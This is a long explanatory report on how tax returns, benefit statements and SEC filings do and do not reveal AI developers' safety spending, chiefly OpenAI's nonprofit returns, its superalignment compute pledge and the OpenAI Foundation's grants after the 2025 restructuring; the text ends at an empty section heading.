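# What nonprofit and public benefit corporation filings reveal about AI developers' safety spending

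## The companies, their legal forms and the papers each must file

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build the large AI models behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. Both say they exist to make advanced AI go well for humanity, and that they put a great deal of money and staff into making their models safe. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a social purpose in their charters. OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic is offering its shares to the public. Each of these arrangements requires filings, and anyone can read much of what is filed.

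No public document has to show how much an AI developer spends on safety. The rules behind these documents don't define safety spending or reserve a line for it, so a figure appears mostly where a developer chooses to give one. Some documents come much closer to showing this spending than others, and which of them exist for a given developer depends almost entirely on its legal form.

### Nonprofit, benefit corporation, listed company

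A tax-exempt nonprofit has no owners to receive its profits, and in exchange for its exemption it must disclose some of its finances. Most such organisations file a yearly return with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, which covers income, spending, assets and the pay of senior people. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) set the threshold for the full form at $200,000 of gross receipts or $500,000 of assets. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, the public can inspect a return and its schedules for three years from its due date or filing date, whichever is later, though a charity may withhold its donors' names.

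The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit here. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes how it was founded in 2015, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and took its current name in an October 2025 restructuring that also turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation held 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, and it appoints the Group's whole board. One of the Foundation's committees oversees safety and security practices across both bodies, but the Group does most of the safety work and pays for it.

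Because of that split, the Foundation's tax return, Form 990, leaves out the Group's spending on researchers and computers. An organisation generally may not include in its return the figures of another organisation with its own tax number. The IRS allows exceptions for cases such as group returns and joint ventures, but these do not seem to cover a corporation with outside stockholders, like the Group. *Openai Inc*, a digest of the nonprofit's returns by the news organisation ProPublica, shows total expenses of $7.8 million for 2024, clearly less than the cost of building and running ChatGPT.

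A charity that does business in California must also send its return to the state's charity registry, which makes it public after accepting it, according to the California Attorney General's *Delinquency* page. A charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a year must also have an independent accountant audit its financial statements. The public can see those statements within nine months of the year's end, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act*. The audit requirement depends on a charity's revenue, regardless of what the charity controls. On ProPublica's figures, OpenAI's nonprofit took in $5.4 million in 2023 and $0.7 million in 2024, so the requirement would have applied in 2023 but not in 2024, even though the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business in both years.

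A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, though California law also uses the name for a kind of charity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic, PBC both take this form. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a benefit statement describing its progress on the public benefit. The statute lets the company's charter or bylaws determine whether it must also make the statement public.

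A PBC does not file a Form 990 with the IRS. The software developer Willison (2026) encountered this difference when someone asked for an Anthropic counterpart to the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns, and there was no yearly filing to check. The search instead turned up a shared folder of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The certificates state the company's purpose, but Willison found them much less interesting than OpenAI's filings. Anthropic has since voluntarily published more than the statute requires of every PBC. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to repeat every year, is public, and the first of its five main parts covers the technical problems of AI safety.

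A company can also give up its benefit status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with reporting duties that were, on paper, stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly outside assessment and a published report on the company's public impact. xAI ended the status about a year later, in May 2024, according to records at Nevada's secretary of state. CNBC reported on the records only the following year, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays its account.

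The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees companies that sell shares to the public. Before the sale, a company files a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors and audited accounts. Afterwards, it files an annual report on Form 10-K. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and began its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors, on 10 November, according to its *Announcements* page. These requirements add to the company's duties as a public benefit corporation.

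OpenAI Group has not yet listed its shares, so its full accounts remain private. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that it is expected to list in 2027. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its accounts now include whatever xAI spends on safety.

OpenAI's restructuring also produced papers that belong to none of these forms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California led to safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases. The veto does not show how much anyone spends on safety.

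### The documents side by side

| Document | Who files it | Where it goes | How often | Can the public read it? | Does anyone audit it? | Is there a place for a safety figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | OpenAI Foundation | IRS, with a copy to California's charity registry | Yearly | Yes, apart from donors' names | Not the return itself | No set line; descriptions of programmes and grants could hold one |
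| Charity's financial statements | OpenAI Foundation, for years with gross revenue of $2 million or more | Open to California's attorney general | Yearly | Yes | Yes | No set line |
| Benefit statement | OpenAI Group PBC; Anthropic, PBC | Stockholders | At least every two years | Only if the company's rules or its own choice allow | The statute does not demand it | Yes, if the board adopts spending as a measure |
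| Public Benefit Report | Anthropic, PBC | The company's website | Yearly, by the company's own undertaking | Yes | The statute does not demand it | Yes, if the company chooses |
| Form S-1 | Anthropic, PBC | SEC | Once, before a share sale | Yes | The annual accounts, yes; the rest, no | No set line; the text could hold one |
| Form 10-K | Companies with listed shares | SEC | Yearly | Yes | The annual accounts, yes; the rest, no | No set line; the text could hold one |

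Audited accounts don't have to show safety spending separately, because accounting rules have no category for AI safety. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow those rules, so the opinion can cover a company's whole research budget without showing how much of it went on preventing harm. The papers that deal with safety, such as benefit statements, don't have to be audited. In a benefit statement, the board chooses both the objectives and how to measure progress toward them.

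The SEC does not fill this gap either. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual notice that the commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy. A prospectus is credible mostly because investors can sue over material statements that turn out to be false. This liability discourages a company from publishing a false safety figure, but it does much less to make the company publish one at all.

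The charity papers, at least, are also old by the time the public sees them, which matters in an industry that changes so quickly. With the usual extension, a charity whose year ends in December has until mid-November of the following year to file in California. The public learned of the OpenAI Foundation's position at the end of 2025 only about eleven months later, around the beginning of December 2026, when press reports such as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity* (2026) appeared.

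### What safety spending may include

Broadly, safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer uses to prevent harm from AI systems. The obvious part is the pay of researchers who work only on safety, such as those who study how a model arrives at its answers or whether it will deceive its users. They also need computing power for their experiments. Before a release, staff and outside specialists test whether the model will help someone make a weapon or break into a network. After the release, other teams watch for misuse and close abusers' accounts. Security staff try to stop thieves from copying the model. A developer, or a charity attached to one, may also give grants to researchers elsewhere.

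Some kinds of safety spending are much easier to isolate in a developer's accounts than others. Grants are easy because the money goes to a named outside recipient. Salaries are manageable for a team that works on safety full time, but harder for engineers who divide their week between safety and other work. Computing power is probably the hardest. A developer buys or rents chips in bulk for every purpose, so the cost of a safety experiment depends on an internal price, and on whether that price includes a share of the hours when chips stand idle. Two honest accountants could therefore reach very different figures for the same experiment.

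Dual-purpose work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions, which makes it less likely to do things its user doesn't want and is also a large part of why people pay for it. Security is also dual-purpose, since a stolen model is a danger to the public and a commercial loss to the company.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists safety and interpretability research among the activities that have both a public benefit and a for-profit value, and gives that as the reason for keeping them inside the company. That commercial value doesn't make the research less useful for safety, but it means readers can't treat the research budget as money the company gave up for the public's sake.

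A developer's reported safety spending can depend heavily on what it counts as safety. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on researchers who work only on safety, $30 million on security and misuse monitoring, and $150 million on training its models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It could report safety spending of $20 million, $50 million or $200 million without making a false entry in its books.

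A developer's accounts do not show how much of its safety spending was extra, meaning money it would not have spent if it had cared only about profit. This is perhaps the number that critics of the companies really want, but calculating it requires an estimate of what the company would have spent for profit alone, and accounts record only actual spending.

Safety spending totals also depend on what counts as harm. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing the effects of AI on jobs. Mass unemployment caused by AI would certainly be a harm, but many people who talk about AI safety mean accidents, misuse and loss of control over the systems, and they would exclude that sum. Either choice is defensible as long as anyone quoting a total says which definition it uses.

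### Three tests for a figure

An outsider can put three questions to any statement about safety spending.

A claim about safety spending needs a figure, which may be in dollars, staff or computing power. "Significant investment" is not a figure, and a percentage of an undisclosed total is not much better.

The definition of safety spending should be precise enough that two people working from the same ledger would reach roughly the same number, so it has to specify how to count dual-purpose work.

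Outsiders can check some figures more thoroughly than others. The check is strong when an independent accountant compares the figure with the company's records and reports on the result. A public list of payments and recipients is weaker but still useful, because a reader can contact the recipients. When a company publishes a number on its own website with no supporting evidence, the reader has to take the company's word for it.

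EconoTimes puts the OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2025 at about $41 million. A charity's grants are among the easier things for an outsider to trace, but this total covers grants of every kind. To use it as a measure of safety spending, someone would first have to go through the recipients and decide which of them count.

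## OpenAI's nonprofit tax returns, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit filed a Form 990 for every year from 2016 to 2024. Through 2018 it employed the researchers and paid for their computers, so its returns show nearly the full cost of OpenAI's work. In 2019 OpenAI moved the research into a for-profit subsidiary, and from then on the returns cover little except grants to outsiders. Based on the purposes OpenAI listed for these grants, $333,333 went to safety research in 2023 and about $6.3 million in 2024. The returns contain no usable figure for safety research by OpenAI's own staff.

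### How the form works

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 follows the standard layout, with the mission and a summary of the year's finances on the first page. In Part III the filer repeats the mission and describes its three largest programmes, giving the total cost of each and the grants included in it. This is probably the best place in the form for a safety figure, because a charity that runs safety research as a separate programme can report its cost there. In 2020, 2023 and 2024 OpenAI reported all its programme spending in one entry and left the other two blank.

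In Part VII, the filer lists every director and officer, whatever they earned, along with key employees and the five best-paid other employees who earned more than $100,000. Separate columns show each person's pay from the nonprofit and from related organisations. The filer also gives each person's average weekly hours and job title, and it chooses the titles itself.

Part IX of the return, the statement of functional expenses, has rows for types of cost, such as wages, legal fees and rent, and columns that divide each cost among programmes, management and fundraising. Safety research and research to make models more capable are both programme work, so their costs go in the same column. Filers can add their own types of cost in a few blank rows, and OpenAI used one in 2020 for cloud computing.

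Much of the useful detail is in the schedules at the back. Schedule I lists each US organisation that received more than $5,000, with its address, tax number, the amount and a few words on the purpose. Schedule R lists related organisations and certain dealings with them. Schedule O is free text in which the filer explains answers given elsewhere in the form.

An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, declaring it true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. Chris Clark, then chief operating officer, signed OpenAI's return for 2020, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed for 2023 and 2024. Under federal tax law, a person who wilfully signs a return they know to be materially false can go to prison for up to three years. The IRS can also charge the organisation a daily penalty for a late or incomplete return, and an organisation that files nothing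 for three years in a row loses its tax exemption. A return can be complete without a figure for safety spending, so these penalties don't pressure a charity to disclose one.

### The figures, year by year

The table draws on the returns and on ProPublica's digest of them. A dash marks an amount the digest does not list separately. The 2017 computing figure comes from press accounts of that year's return.

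| Year | Revenue | Total expenses | Grants | Computing | What the spending or the programme description covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | – | – | The nonprofit's own research; wages were 59% of expenses |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | – | About $7.9 million | The nonprofit's own research; wages were 51% of expenses |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | – | – | The nonprofit's own research; wages were 26% of expenses |
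| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million | $150,000 | – | First year of the subsidiary; one wage line is negative |
| 2020 | $3.5 million | $13.0 million | $10.3 million | $51,337 | GPT-3 and other research by the subsidiary; a $10 million grant to a basic income charity |
| 2021 | $11,728 | $1.4 million | – | – | Two technical staff among the people listed |
| 2022 | $44,485 | $1.3 million | $363,333 | – | One technical employee among the people listed |
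| 2023 | $5.4 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | No line | GPT-4 and safety research by the subsidiary, without costs; grants on AI ethics and rule-making |
| 2024 | $0.7 million | $7.8 million | $7.6 million | No line | Models and safety research by the subsidiary, without costs; grants mostly for safety research |

Even revenue totals depend on accounting choices. OpenAI explained in its *Schedule O* for 2018 that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The nonprofit counted the money in 2017 in its audited accounts and in 2018 in its tax return. As a result, Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes nonprofit data, shows two figures for 2018 revenue, each correct under its own accounting rules: $30.0 million in the audited accounts and $50.0 million in the return.

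### When the nonprofit did the research itself

The nonprofit spent $91.5 million between 2016 and 2018. Those are the only years for which an outsider might find OpenAI's own safety research in its public returns, because the returns included both the researchers' wages and the computing bills.

The expense lines do show how OpenAI's work was changing. Wages fell from $14.6 million in 2017 to $13.2 million in 2018, while total expenses rose by almost $23 million. The growth therefore came from other costs, which reached $36.1 million in 2018, according to Civic Intelligence. Computing was probably a large part of the growth, since OpenAI had already spent more than a quarter of its budget on cloud computing in 2017 and its experiments were getting bigger.

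None of these lines separates safety research from other research. Spending on computing is listed as computing, whether researchers used it to study how a model might go wrong or to train a program to play video games.

The pay table doesn't identify safety spending either. For 2018, it lists John Schulman as senior researcher ($541,667), Jakub Pachocki as research lead ($416,667) and Dario Amodei as research director ($384,167). Amodei had co-written a well-known 2016 paper on safety problems in machine learning, and later co-founded Anthropic. The return gives no basis for deciding how much of his salary to count as safety spending. Most of the other researchers earned too little to be named.

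Some of the work served both safety and commercial purposes, so better labels would not have removed the difficulty. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system from people's judgments about which of two behaviours they preferred, and presented it as a step towards safer AI. The same approach later helped turn raw language models into assistants that people would pay to use. The project could reasonably have counted as safety research in 2017 and as product development by 2023.

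### How the subsidiary emptied the return

In 2019 the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, although OpenAI had not cut back its research. Most of the costs had moved to OpenAI LP, a partnership OpenAI had created that could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 contains the clearest account of the arrangement. In Schedule O, the nonprofit reported that it had contributed assets to the partnership and controlled it through its general partner, the partner that manages it. The partnership agreement had to put the charitable purpose ahead of the other partners' profits, so in legal terms the nonprofit was still pursuing its mission through the partnership. But the nonprofit's return did not show how the partnership spent its money, because a partnership files its own tax return, which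 the IRS keeps confidential.

The nonprofit still incurred some costs, mainly for offices and staff it shared with the partnership. Schedule R for 2020 lists $3,195,448 for shared facilities and other assets and $691,685 for shared employees. These add up to the $3,887,133 that the partnership reimbursed. The reimbursement does not appear in the nonprofit's revenue, and it exceeds the nonprofit's total non-grant expenses of about $2.7 million. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI subtracted the reimbursed costs before reporting its expenses in Part IX.

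Other odd figures fit that explanation. The people listed in Part VII for 2020 earned $1.04 million from the nonprofit, yet the salary lines in Part IX, which should cover them and everyone else, total only $613,861. In 2019, according to ProPublica, the line for ordinary salaries and wages was minus $1.26 million. That line can be negative if a charity receives more in reimbursements than it has left to report there. The returns therefore understate even the costs that the nonprofit initially paid.

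Computing almost disappeared from the nonprofit's expenses. The 2020 return lists $51,337 for cloud computing, and its schedule of non-cash gifts records a donation of computing services worth exactly that amount. It seems that the nonprofit bought no cloud computing that year and recorded only what it had been given. In the same return, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, as an accomplishment achieved through control of the partnership. The nonprofit could claim the research in Part III while another organisation recorded the cost.

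The 2020 description also includes two items that many people would count as safety work, without listing a cost for either. One is Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual parts of neural networks respond to, which OpenAI offered as an aid to understanding complicated systems. The other is OpenAI's practice of reviewing every outside app built on its models before launch.

OpenAI's arrangement kept its subsidiaries' spending out of the nonprofit's tax return, although a partner in a business often has to report a share of its income and expenses. In the 2024 return, OpenAI wrote that the subsidiaries' activities "would not flow through" to the nonprofit, and presented this as a safeguard for the tax exemption. The nonprofit held a small investment interest and a right to any profits left after investors and employees had reached their caps. It was allocated no income or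 loss for 2024, so it had no share of the subsidiaries' spending to report.

OpenAI's Schedule R for 2020 lists the partnership, its general partner and one corporation as related organizations. The 2024 schedule lists the general partner, three partnerships and nine corporations, in places including Ireland, Singapore and Japan. OpenAI gave the main activity of every one as "Research and Technology" and entered no figures for the nonprofit's share of their income and assets. It also answered yes to questions about shared facilities and reimbursements but listed no amounts, possibly because they fell below the reporting thresholds.

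The payroll shows the same change on a smaller scale. The nonprofit reported 11 employees in 2020, two in 2023 and one in 2024. In 2024, Altman worked an average of five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations, which provided all of his reported pay.

Audited accounts for the whole group could have supplied the missing information. For 2020 and 2023, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit was included in independently audited consolidated statements, which combine the accounts of a parent and the organisations it controls. In 2020 it also wrote that its financial statements were available on request. Wired reported in January 2024 that when it asked for the documents, OpenAI said its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement that left out most of its operations. In the 2024 return, OpenAI wrote that it would make no documents public "except as required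 by law". The nonprofit had no audit that year, only a more limited check by an outside accountant.

### The safety money that remains visible

After 2019, grants are the main item left to examine. In 2020, almost all of the grant money went to UBI Charitable, a basic income charity that received $10 million. Most of the rest went to civil rights and racial justice groups. None of the listed grants has a safety purpose, so the nonprofit's $13 million of expenses that year is a poor guide to its safety budget.

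The 2023 grants are harder to classify. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, the only grant with safety in its stated purpose is $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The return also lists $333,333 to Duke University for research on AI morality, and seven grants totaling $748,000 for projects on public participation in how AI systems should behave. The safety total is probably $333,333 if safety means preventing accidents and misuse, but it could be $1.4 million if safety also requires AI systems to follow rules the public has agreed to.

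Foreign grants are less transparent. OpenAI reported $288,000 for "AI Research" to four organisations in Europe and East Asia, but Schedule F, which covers foreign grants, identifies them only by region, so readers can't ask them how they used the money.

Of the $7.6 million in grants OpenAI reported for 2024, 14 payments totalling $4.93 million were labelled "Superalignment Research Grant". Superalignment is OpenAI's term for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. These payments included $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, and $524,000 to Stanford University. A further $1 million went to an organisation called Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund", and the Center for AI Safety received another $333,333. Together these grants come to $6,260,333, or 82% of the year's total. Including the $500,000 that OpenAI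 gave for research on AI and economic opportunity would raise the safety figure by only 8%, so it depends far less on how safety spending is defined than it did in 2023.

This is the easiest safety figure to check in any of the nine returns, because it is in dollars and the recipients are public. The return is good evidence that the nonprofit paid for safety research, but it shows little about how much research the payments bought. OpenAI wrote in the same schedule only that it "may require" a written agreement or regular reports from a recipient, depending on the grant.

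Excluding grants, the nonprofit spent $164,975 in 2024. The largest items were $75,163 for accounting and $47,000 for depreciation and similar charges. It spent $12,933 on wages and $15,250 on bank fees.

OpenAI as a whole spent far more than its nonprofit. In September 2024 the New York Times reported, from financial documents it had seen, that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion for the year, which implies costs of roughly $8.7 billion, excluding pay in shares. The nonprofit's total expenses of $7,775,308 were about one dollar in every 1,100 of that. The New York Times figures were a forecast, but the nonprofit's share would still be very small after any plausible correction.

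The return does not include a figure for the subsidiaries' safety work, so we cannot conclude from it that OpenAI spent less than a thousandth of its budget on safety.

OpenAI described some of that work in Part III of its 2024 return, without saying what it cost. It mentioned deliberative alignment, a training method in which a model learns the text of its safety rules and reasons about them. It also listed the board's new Safety and Security Committee and two papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI presented these as progress on its mission, in the same list as an early showing of the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini model. The one cost figure it gave covers neither the safety work nor the product launches.

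The return includes one small figure related to the committee, its chair's pay. Part III names Zico Kolter as chair, and Part VII shows that Kolter worked an average of five hours a week as a director and received $53,494 from a related organisation. That sum covers all of Kolter's work on the board, including work outside the committee.

### The mission statement and the word "safely"

Many readers noticed that OpenAI's mission statement changed in the 2024 return. In the 2023 return, OpenAI gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added that its goal was to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI, with the benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible. In the 2024 return, the whole mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new version omits the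 word "safely", the remark about financial return and the passage on sharing the benefits.

The earlier history makes the removal of "safely" look a little less dramatic. In papers from the time of its early bylaws, OpenAI (2017) spoke of helping the world "build safe AI technology" and of openly sharing its plans and capabilities. By 2020 OpenAI had dropped the promise of openness from the mission in its return but kept the phrase about safe technology. The mission's main sentence was then about advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and it did not include "safely". OpenAI added the word between the 2020 and 2023 returns and later removed it.

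The shorter sentence was not new either, since it matches the mission in the charter OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI's page about its structure gives the same sentence and says the mission "continues to guide everything we do". A plausible innocent explanation is that someone replaced an old paragraph in the tax form with the wording OpenAI used elsewhere, but that doesn't explain the timing. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring, and a suspicious reader could fairly point out that the deleted words included those about not needing to make money.

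Other parts of the return suggest that nobody considered every word. The 2023 text mentions a past programme called OpenAI Scholars and describes the nonprofit as the governing body for all of OpenAI. By the 2024 version, the nonprofit had been renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the text calls the programme "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and the nonprofit the governing body for "all of OpenAI Foundation". These changes look very much like the result of a search-and-replace. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" also still appears further down the same page, in the passage about the safety committee.

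The mission statement on the nonprofit's tax return is almost worthless as evidence about spending. The nonprofit's safety-labelled grants rose almost nineteenfold, from $333,333 to $6.26 million, between the return that had "safely" in its mission and the return that did not. The grants and the new mission also date from different times, because the grants went out in 2024 and OpenAI wrote the mission in late 2025. The rise in grants is not proof that the company cared more about safety, because the return covers so little of its money.

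Removing the mention of safety from OpenAI's mission statement weakens accountability, even if no budget changed. A mission statement is a public commitment that regulators, donors and staff can quote to an organisation's leaders. Critics who argue that OpenAI has neglected safety can no longer point to a mention of it in the latest statement.

### The pledge of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years.

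OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, but an outsider would have struggled to check whether it kept that promise. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not calculate what 20% came to. "Secured" might have meant only chips already running, or also chips that suppliers had contracted to deliver later. Because there were no yearly targets, OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking its promise. It would also have had to decide which experiments counted toward the 20%. OpenAI could have fixed these problems by publishing a page of definitions and a yearly total.

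The 2023 return covers the year of the pledge. In Part III, OpenAI mentioned its safety research in general terms, including red teaming by outside experts and tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not mention the pledge or the team there. Part IX shows nothing for information technology and has no line for computing. The subsidiaries bought the computing power, so the cost of whatever the team received would not have appeared in the return.

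Sutskever's entry in the pay table is one indirect trace of the superalignment team. Sutskever, who was on the nonprofit's board for part of 2023, received nothing from the nonprofit and $300,000 from related organisations. Sutskever was also chief scientist of the whole company, so counting any of this salary as superalignment spending requires guessing how much time went to that work.

The 2024 return lists $4.93 million in "superalignment" grants to universities and other outside groups. OpenAI had pledged computing power for its own work, so these cash grants are no evidence that it kept the pledge.

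The evidence that OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the promised 20% of computing power comes from former staff and the press. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman's reply to Leike's criticism gave no computing figures but said that there was a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it.

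It seems likely that the team got much less computing power than it expected, since Leike was in a position to know and the people Fortune spoke to described the same problem. The size of the shortfall is harder to establish, because anonymous accounts of rejected requests don't give a percentage, and OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of the computing power in the later years. Internal records of each team's computing use, compared with the total secured by July 2023, would show how much the team received. A Form 990 would not have included those records even if the nonprofit had still been buying the chips, because Part IX would have combined all teams' computing expenses.

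## The OpenAI Foundation since the 2025 restructuring

The OpenAI Foundation is now one of the richest charities in the world, and it has promised $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience. It hasn't announced a separate amount for AI safety or said when it will spend the money. The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, probably little of it for safety. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California include a yearly public report on its mission, but none of the known terms requires a safety budget.

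### What the Foundation owns and controls

On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged its earlier interest in OpenAI's business for a 26% stake in OpenAI Group PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to receive more shares later). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the warrant pays out only if the Group's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

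ProPublica lists the nonprofit's total assets as $14.7 million at the end of 2024. EconoTimes reports that a year later it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. New investors have probably diluted the stake since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that the stake may have fallen to about 22% of the company, worth roughly $190 billion, after a funding round in March 2026.

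A charity's tax return lists shares such as the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group only as an asset with a value. The Foundation's assets could therefore grow more than ten-thousandfold in a year without its return including any more information about the Group's safety work.

The Foundation can find out about that work. It appoints and can remove the Group's directors, although other stockholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can stop a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all the Group's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. Kolter could presumably see a safety budget if the Group's board discussed one, but has no duty to publish it.

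### The $25 billion commitment

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it made a funding commitment that the OpenAI Foundation's website describes as an initial $25 billion across two programmes, "Life Sciences and Curing Diseases" and "AI Resilience". The website gives only a combined total, so the Foundation could meet the commitment by spending $24 billion on health and $1 billion on resilience, or by dividing the money evenly.

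AI resilience is also broader than AI safety. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement of the new structure, defines it as maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks, and promises support for "practical technical solutions". Research on controlling a powerful model would clearly qualify, and software that helps a hospital use AI well might also qualify on a generous reading. Even if the Foundation published the amount for AI resilience, a reader would still need the individual grants to work out how much went to safety.

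In November 2025, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not said when it would pay out the money. The Foundation first indicated its pace of spending in March 2026, when it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Fortune (2026) reported that this money would support health research and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the aim was to help solve humanity's hardest problems while making society resilient as AI advances.

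At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend $25 billion. It may well spend faster, since the $1 billion is a minimum for one year. It is also unclear how much of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion commitment. By March the Foundation had added two areas to the two programmes it had named in October: jobs and economic impact, and support for communities.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires that month and put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of AI resilience. Before then, it had few people who could choose and supervise large grants, which may partly explain the slow start. It still had no chief executive in September 2026.

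### What the Foundation has pledged and granted

Press coverage often runs together a promise to spend money, a grant to a named recipient and a payment. The table keeps them apart.

| Date | What the Foundation announced or did | Amount | Stage | Amount for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | People-First AI Fund for nonprofits and community work | $50 million | Pledged; some of it probably granted in 2025 | None stated |
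| October 2025 | Commitment to health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged, without a date | No separate figure |
| Whole of 2025 | Grants to more than 200 organisations | About $41 million | Granted | Not separated in the press figures |
| March 2026 | Planned spending over the next year | At least $1 billion | Planned | No separate figure |
| June 2026 | Founding partner of RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI | No figure in Not For Private Gain's account | Announced | None, unless safety includes effects on jobs |

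The table has no row for money paid because even the $41 million may include money that recipients had not yet received. A charity can record a grant when it promises the money or when it sends it, depending on its accounting method.

With the usual extension, the Foundation's 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026, and the Foundation appears to have filed it. EconoTimes published totals for 2025 on 4 December, less than three weeks after the deadline. It didn't name a source, but the totals are the kind of figures a Form 990 reports.

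According to the published totals, more than 200 organisations shared about $41 million in 2025, so the average grant was at most about $205,000. OpenAI's 14 "superalignment" grants in 2024 averaged about $352,000 and went mostly to university researchers. The smaller 2025 grants look much more like those of the People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI set up for nonprofits and other groups with a social mission. If the Foundation repeated its 2024 safety grants of about $6.3 million, they would make up 15% of the 2025 total. This is guesswork, but anyone with the return can use the list of recipients in Schedule I to count the safety grants.

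The nonprofit had net assets of only $14.0 million at the end of 2024, so it could not have funded the $41 million of grants it made in 2025 from savings alone. The rest must have come from new income, a sale of assets or borrowing. If it came from OpenAI's business, the grants were in effect company spending that became public because it passed through a charity.

### Why grants are visible and the Group's own work is not

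If the OpenAI Foundation gave a university $5 million to study whether OpenAI's models deceive their users, it would have to report the university's name, the amount and the purpose on its tax return. If OpenAI Group spent the same amount on its own researchers to do this work, the spending would not appear on the Foundation's return, because the Group files a separate, confidential return.

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff to do safety research. Taylor answered that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". By Taylor's account, the Foundation's return covers only the safety work that OpenAI pays others to do.

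The Foundation's reported spending may leave out some of the resources it uses. Under its agreement with California, the Group must provide the Foundation with free staff and services when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. Charities leave donated staff time out of the revenue and expenses they report on Form 990, so an engineer who spent a year helping the Safety and Security Committee might add nothing to the Foundation's reported costs.

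The division also allows visible safety spending to rise while the total stays the same. If the Foundation paid for outside safety tests that the Group would otherwise have bought, the Foundation's return would show a new safety programme, although OpenAI as a whole would have spent no more on safety. Not For Private Gain raised a related concern about RAISE US, the project to retrain workers. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses, whereas OpenAI took part through its charity.

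### Public charity or private foundation

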